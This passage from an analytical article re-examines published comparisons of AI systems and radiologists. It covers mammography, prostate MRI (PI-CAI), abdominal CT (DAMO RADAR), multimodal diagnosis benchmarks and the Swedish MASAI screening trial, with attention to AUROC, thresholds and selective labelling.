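The AI's AUROC was also lower in the reader study than on the full US set, by 0.071, so the selected cases were probably harder, and the radiologists' low score shouldn't be attributed to the laboratory setting alone. The gap between the AI and the radiologists was only slightly larger than the 0.10 estimated from the US clinical decisions, which other radiologists had made in their normal work. It differed more between countries than between the laboratory and the clinic. Someone who saw only the reader study would expect the AI to beat British radiologists by far more than it did.

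### PI-CAI and prostate MRI

PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI) is an international project that tests AI on MRI scans of the prostate. Its main study, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024), compared an AI with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 scans. The study tested how well they detected cancer of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, which doctors usually consider significant. Of the patients, 133 had it. The AI's AUROC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86.

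The design avoids several of the usual problems. In the reading sessions, described in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024), radiologists gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100 as well as PI-RADS grades, so the researchers had real ROC curves. The researchers used tissue examination and at least three years of follow-up to establish who had cancer. They used the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis, and the lower limit of the interval for the AI's lead was 0.02.

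The radiologists' operating point offers a check on how well they used the scale. Counting PI-RADS 3 or higher as positive, they had an average sensitivity of 0.894 and a specificity of 0.577. Joining that point to the ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.736, and the equal-variance binormal model gives 0.846. The reported AUROC of 0.86 is close to the binormal figure, so ties in the scores can't have lowered the radiologists' AUROC much.

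Both sides also had similar information. According to the protocol for a later study (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*), the AI used the patient's age, prostate volume and level of PSA, a blood protein that prostate cancer can raise. The radiologists had all of these. They also saw contrast-enhanced images that the AI did not use, but these raised their average AUROC only from 0.853 to 0.859.

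Several other choices probably helped the AI. The radiologists used a web-based viewer and could not consult colleagues. The AI had trained on 9,107 scans from three of the four hospitals that supplied the test scans, while the radiologists worked at 45 centres and many would have been used to different scanners. About a quarter of the radiologists did not meet the European criteria for an expert in prostate MRI. The experts had an AUROC of 0.869 and the others 0.833, so the AI led the experts by about 0.04 and the others by about 0.08.

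The AI was also a team. It averaged five algorithms, the best performers in PI-CAI, and the study compared that average with radiologists working alone. Suppose that five radiologists each had an AUROC of 0.86 (a d′ of 1.53) and that their scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each group of patients. Extending the earlier formula for two readers to five gives:

d′ = 1.53 × √(5 ÷ 3) = 1.97

AUROC = Φ(1.97 ÷ √2) = 0.92

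Five average radiologists who combined their scores perfectly would then match the AI. The AI's result is just as useful, because a hospital can run five algorithms far more easily than it can employ five radiologists for each scan. But it is weaker evidence that a single algorithm reads these scans better than a single radiologist.

Saha and colleagues (2024) also compared the AI with the readings that radiologists had made in routine care for 1,000 patients, and the AI did not outperform the radiologists in this comparison. For each comparison in the table, the AI's threshold is set so that its sensitivity matches the radiologists'. Its specificity in the reader study is calculated from the reported finding that it raised 50.4% fewer false alarms than the radiologists.

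| Comparison | Sensitivity of both | AI's specificity | Radiologists' specificity | AI's binormal AUROC | Radiologists' binormal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study, 400 scans | 0.894 | 0.790 | 0.577 | 0.927 | 0.846 |
| Routine readings, 1,000 scans | 0.961 | 0.689 | 0.690 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The AI's figure rises by 0.018 from the reader study to the larger set, perhaps only because the larger set was a little easier. The radiologists' figure rises by 0.099. In routine care they had the patient's history and could discuss difficult cases with colleagues, so some of the rise is probably real. But their readings also influenced who had a biopsy, so the selective labels problem applies again. The published figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

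According to the abstract, non-inferiority to routine care "was not confirmed". But the lower limit for the difference in specificity was −0.04, inside the margin of −0.05, so by the usual rule the AI was non-inferior, though it did not show superiority.

Two other prostate studies show how strongly the choice of patients can affect the radiologists' figures. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, which tested 252 patients at six UK sites, the AI had an AUROC of 0.91 and the original radiologists 0.95. The researchers assumed that men with a negative scan and no biopsy were healthy, so a cancer the radiologists missed in this group would have counted as a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* included only men who had a biopsy, and 86.5% of the 959 men in the analysis had significant cancer. Both AUROCs in that study were much lower, between 0.73 and 0.77, with no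 significant difference between the AI and the radiologists.

At the same PI-RADS threshold, the radiologists' specificity was 73% in the UK study and 20.9% in the study of biopsied men. Restricting a study to biopsied men lowers specificity by excluding the healthy patients who are easiest to identify as healthy, so the gap is not evidence of a difference in skill.

### The 2026 follow-up in three new populations

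In October 2026, the PI-CAI researchers published a test of a newer AI, PI-CAI-2B, on scans from three trials in other hospitals. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 in PRIME, a trial in men referred for diagnosis, and 0.89 in STHLM3-MRI and 0.84 in IP1-PROSTAGRAM, both screening trials. Hall gives no AUROC for radiologists, so there is no AUROC gap to re-examine.

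The reported comparison uses agreement with the "standard of care diagnosis" instead. In PRIME, the AI matched that diagnosis in 83% of cases and radiologists in 67.4%. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%. Given the protocol, these gaps may not be the large leads for the AI that they appear to be.

The radiologists' percentages almost certainly don't come from the new scans. Saha and colleagues (2025) planned to estimate them from the 62 radiologists in the original reader study, who agreed with the correct diagnosis in 89.5% of patients with significant cancer and 58.1% of those without. About 30% of the men in PRIME had significant cancer, so the estimate for that trial is:

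0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

This is almost exactly the 67.4% that Hall reports. The AI's result therefore comes from men in PRIME, while the human result comes from test readings of scans from Dutch and Norwegian patients, adjusted for how common cancer was. The comparison favours the AI if the PRIME scans were easier than the original ones, and the radiologists if they were harder.

The thresholds also differ. The radiologists' figure for PRIME counts PI-RADS 3 or higher as positive, a cautious threshold that accepts many false alarms in order to miss few cancers. The plan for the AI was to use the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The protocol includes a simulation with 30% of patients diseased, which shows what this does to agreement:

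| Simulated AI's AUROC | Agreement at the radiologists' specificity | Agreement at the best Youden's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.90 | 68.5% | 82.5% |

A hypothetical AI with an AUROC of 0.85, close to the 0.86 of the actual AI in PRIME, would agree with the diagnosis in 67.0% of cases if its threshold were set to match the radiologists' caution. That is no better than the radiologists' estimated rate. The choice of threshold could therefore account for most or all of the AI's 15.6-point lead in PRIME.

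Agreement is also a poor measure because a program can score highly without finding any cancers. If 4% of the men in IP1-PROSTAGRAM had significant cancer, the rate assumed in its protocol, a program that classified every man as healthy would agree with the diagnosis 96% of the time, more often than either the AI or the radiologists.

Saha and colleagues (2025) had a good reason not to make diagnostic accuracy the main result, because between 33% and 67% of the men in each trial had a negative scan and no biopsy or follow-up to confirm it. Expert radiologists had to agree that these men were clear, and the main analysis treats their opinion as correct.

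To calculate the AUROCs, the researchers planned to impute the missing diagnoses statistically. They would give each man without a confirmed diagnosis a 3% chance of significant cancer, adjusted for his age and PSA level, draw a diagnosis for him 100 times, and average the 100 resulting AUROCs. The imputation does not use the image, so recognising a hidden tumour does little to raise an AI's AUROC. The AI's measured AUROC is therefore too low, by an amount that depends on how many such tumours there are.

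A secondary analysis compared the AI with the original readings of the same men, and its results varied between trials. At a threshold with high specificity, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers in STHLM3-MRI but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it led to over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies and found a similar number of significant cancers. The researchers conclude that the AI was comparable to standard care, which the evidence supports better than the stronger claim suggested by the agreement figures.

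### A general model for abdominal CT

Most imaging AI looks for one disease or a few. DAMO RADAR, which Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital of Zhejiang University published in *Science* in September 2026, covers 146 findings in 18 abdominal structures on contrast-enhanced CT. According to the team's summary, *RADAR*, the model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and their reports, without manual labelling.

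*首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, reports that the model and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions each judged CT scans from 300 patients. The model's average performance was better than that of 23 radiologists and slightly worse than that of the other three.

News stories also report an AUROC of 0.913 for the model, averaged over 146 findings in nearly 40,000 routine examinations. The 26 radiologists did not read those examinations, so this figure can't be used to calculate an AUROC gap between them and the model. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the measure in the reader study as average accuracy. If that is right, the result depends on the model's threshold and on how common each finding was, and it can't be converted into a difference in AUROC.

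The "23 of 26" result depends on which radiologists took part. Eleven were senior and 15 were junior. All three who beat the model were senior, so the model outperformed every junior radiologist and eight of the 11 senior ones (73%). If the study had included only the senior radiologists, the same readings would have produced a less striking headline.

The radiologists seem to have worked without the patients' symptoms, medical histories or laboratory results, since 澎湃新闻 notes that real diagnoses also draw on these. This favours the model, and the effect could be large for some abdominal conditions. For example, raised pancreatic enzymes in the blood can point to an inflamed pancreas that looks nearly normal on CT.

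Neither article explains who decided which findings were present. 新智元 reports AUROCs between 0.891 and 0.984 for four types of cancer in two groups of patients for whom tissue examination was the standard. Many of the other findings have no tissue test, and with tens of thousands of scans, the labels probably came from radiologists' reports. Such labels could raise or lower the model's AUROC. If a report omitted a finding, a correct detection would count as a false alarm, but a model trained on reports may also have learned to omit what radiologists tend to leave out, which would raise its AUROC.

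Across eight outside centres, the model's average AUROC was about 0.895, though each centre covered only 68 to 136 of the findings. This makes it unlikely that the model relies mainly on traces of one hospital's scanners. The results don't show how radiologists would have done on those scans.

### Multimodal models that name a diagnosis

Researchers also test general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini on medical images, often by asking for a diagnosis in words. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees. Newer models have since replaced both, so these 2025 scores don't show the limit of what such models can do now.

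Much of the argument about AUROC does not apply to a test like this. The test involves no threshold or curve, so radiologists are not disadvantaged by giving yes-or-no answers or by having their operating points averaged. Both sides do the same task, and naming a diagnosis is closer to a radiologist's normal work than moving a slider. A model that guesses blindly among hundreds of diseases would score close to zero, not 50%, so a score of 30% shows real knowledge.

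The open-ended format also leaves no answer options for a model to exploit, as the text-only model did on ReXVQA.

Other problems remain or get worse:

- The cases call for a "spot diagnosis", one that an expert can recognise from the image. Cases that baffle everyone are unlikely to qualify, which favours experienced radiologists.
- A case set built around diagnoses can't measure how often a model sees disease in a healthy patient. A model could score well and still be useless for screening.
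- Selected images take away the radiologist's usual freedom to scroll through a whole scan. They also spare the model the job of finding the one abnormal slice among hundreds.
- With 50 cases, each is worth two percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the trainees amounts to three cases.

The 53-point gap between GPT-5 and the board-certified radiologists was far too large to be due to chance, but it can't be compared with a gap of 0.05 in AUROC. A model that ranks "pneumonia" just below "lung cancer" for a patient with pneumonia names the wrong diagnosis, but it might still separate patients with pneumonia from healthy people very well.

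### The comparisons side by side

The last column gives a size only where the published figures allow one.

| Comparison | Reported result | What favours the AI | What favours the radiologists | After re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney and colleagues, UK clinical decisions | AI's AUROC 0.889, none for radiologists | Pooled operating point | History and earlier mammograms; influence on who had tests | AI ahead by about 0.02 before any correction for pooling, possibly by nothing |
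| McKinney and colleagues, US clinical decisions | AI's AUROC 0.811, none for radiologists | Pooled operating point | History and earlier mammograms; influence on who had tests | AI ahead by about 0.10 before any correction for pooling |
| McKinney and colleagues, reader study | 0.740 against 0.625 | Test conditions | History and earlier mammograms | Lead of 0.115, similar to the US clinical estimate |
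| PI-CAI, reader study | 0.91 against 0.86 | Web viewer; no colleagues; familiar hospitals; five algorithms against one reader | Contrast-enhanced images, worth about 0.006 | AI ahead by 0.04 against experts, probably less in normal working conditions |
| PI-CAI, routine readings | Equal sensitivity, specificity 0.689 against 0.690 | Pooled operating point | History and colleagues; influence on who had a biopsy | No gap at this threshold; net direction of the bias unknown |
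| PI-CAI-2B in PRIME | 83% against 67.4% agreement | A less cautious threshold | Expert opinion as the truth for unbiopsied men, which counts new finds against the AI | AUROC gap unknown; the threshold may explain the whole lead |
| DAMO RADAR | Better than 23 of 26 radiologists | Little or no clinical information; 15 junior readers | None identified | AUROC gap and net direction unknown |
| *Radiology's Last Exam*, GPT-5 | 30% against 83% correct | Images already selected | Cases that experts can recognise | AUROC does not apply |

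The human baseline is least certain in the clinical comparisons, although these may seem the most realistic. The radiologists had their usual resources, but they gave only yes-or-no decisions and helped determine which cancers were found. PI-CAI's reader study has the best measurements but the least natural working conditions, and its routine comparison has the opposite strengths. The AI outperforms the radiologists in the reader study and matches them in the routine comparison, and these results are more informative together than either is alone.

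### The Swedish screening trial

Health services mainly want to know how introducing AI affects patients. The best evidence so far comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each mammogram with a low or intermediate score, and two read each of those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms. Radiologists still decided which women to recall.

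Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Doctors worry about these because screening missed some of them and others grow fast.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
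| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in that group, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial establishes non-inferiority, because the upper end of the interval is below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers set in advance, but it does not establish a reduction, because the interval includes 1.

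Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. The AI group had 420 cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the extra 65 may be cancers that screening is meant to catch early and that would otherwise have appeared at a later screening. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those also raises the measured sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds could help distinguish the two.

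Radiologists in the trial worked with their usual equipment and information, on women with the usual low rate of cancer, and their decisions affected the women's care. The results don't depend on an ROC curve, a confidence scale or a guess about how laboratory readings relate to clinical ones. Randomisation also deals with much of the selective labels problem, because the trial compares outcomes in two similar groups of women, so nobody has to work out what a biopsy would have shown in a woman whom only the AI suspected.

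But the trial doesn't show whether the AI alone reads mammograms better than a radiologist. It compares two ways of organising a screening programme, with radiologists working in both and no group in which the AI decided alone. The extra cancers may have been found because the AI marked them on the images, because its risk scores made radiologists more alert, or both. Radiologists could have benefited from an AI with a lower AUROC than theirs if it made different mistakes, or gained nothing from one with a higher AUROC if they ignored it.

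*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective analysis by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme, all of them 3D mammograms. The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.93, and giving it the women's earlier scans made no significant difference. The researchers calculated that sending only the high-risk examinations to a radiologist could reduce human readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

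That calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did before. MASAI's researchers could observe what radiologists did when they had the AI's scores. Studies of prostate MRI may soon provide more direct evidence about AI working alone. MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reports the launch of an international trial to test whether AI can match expert radiologists at detecting significant disease.
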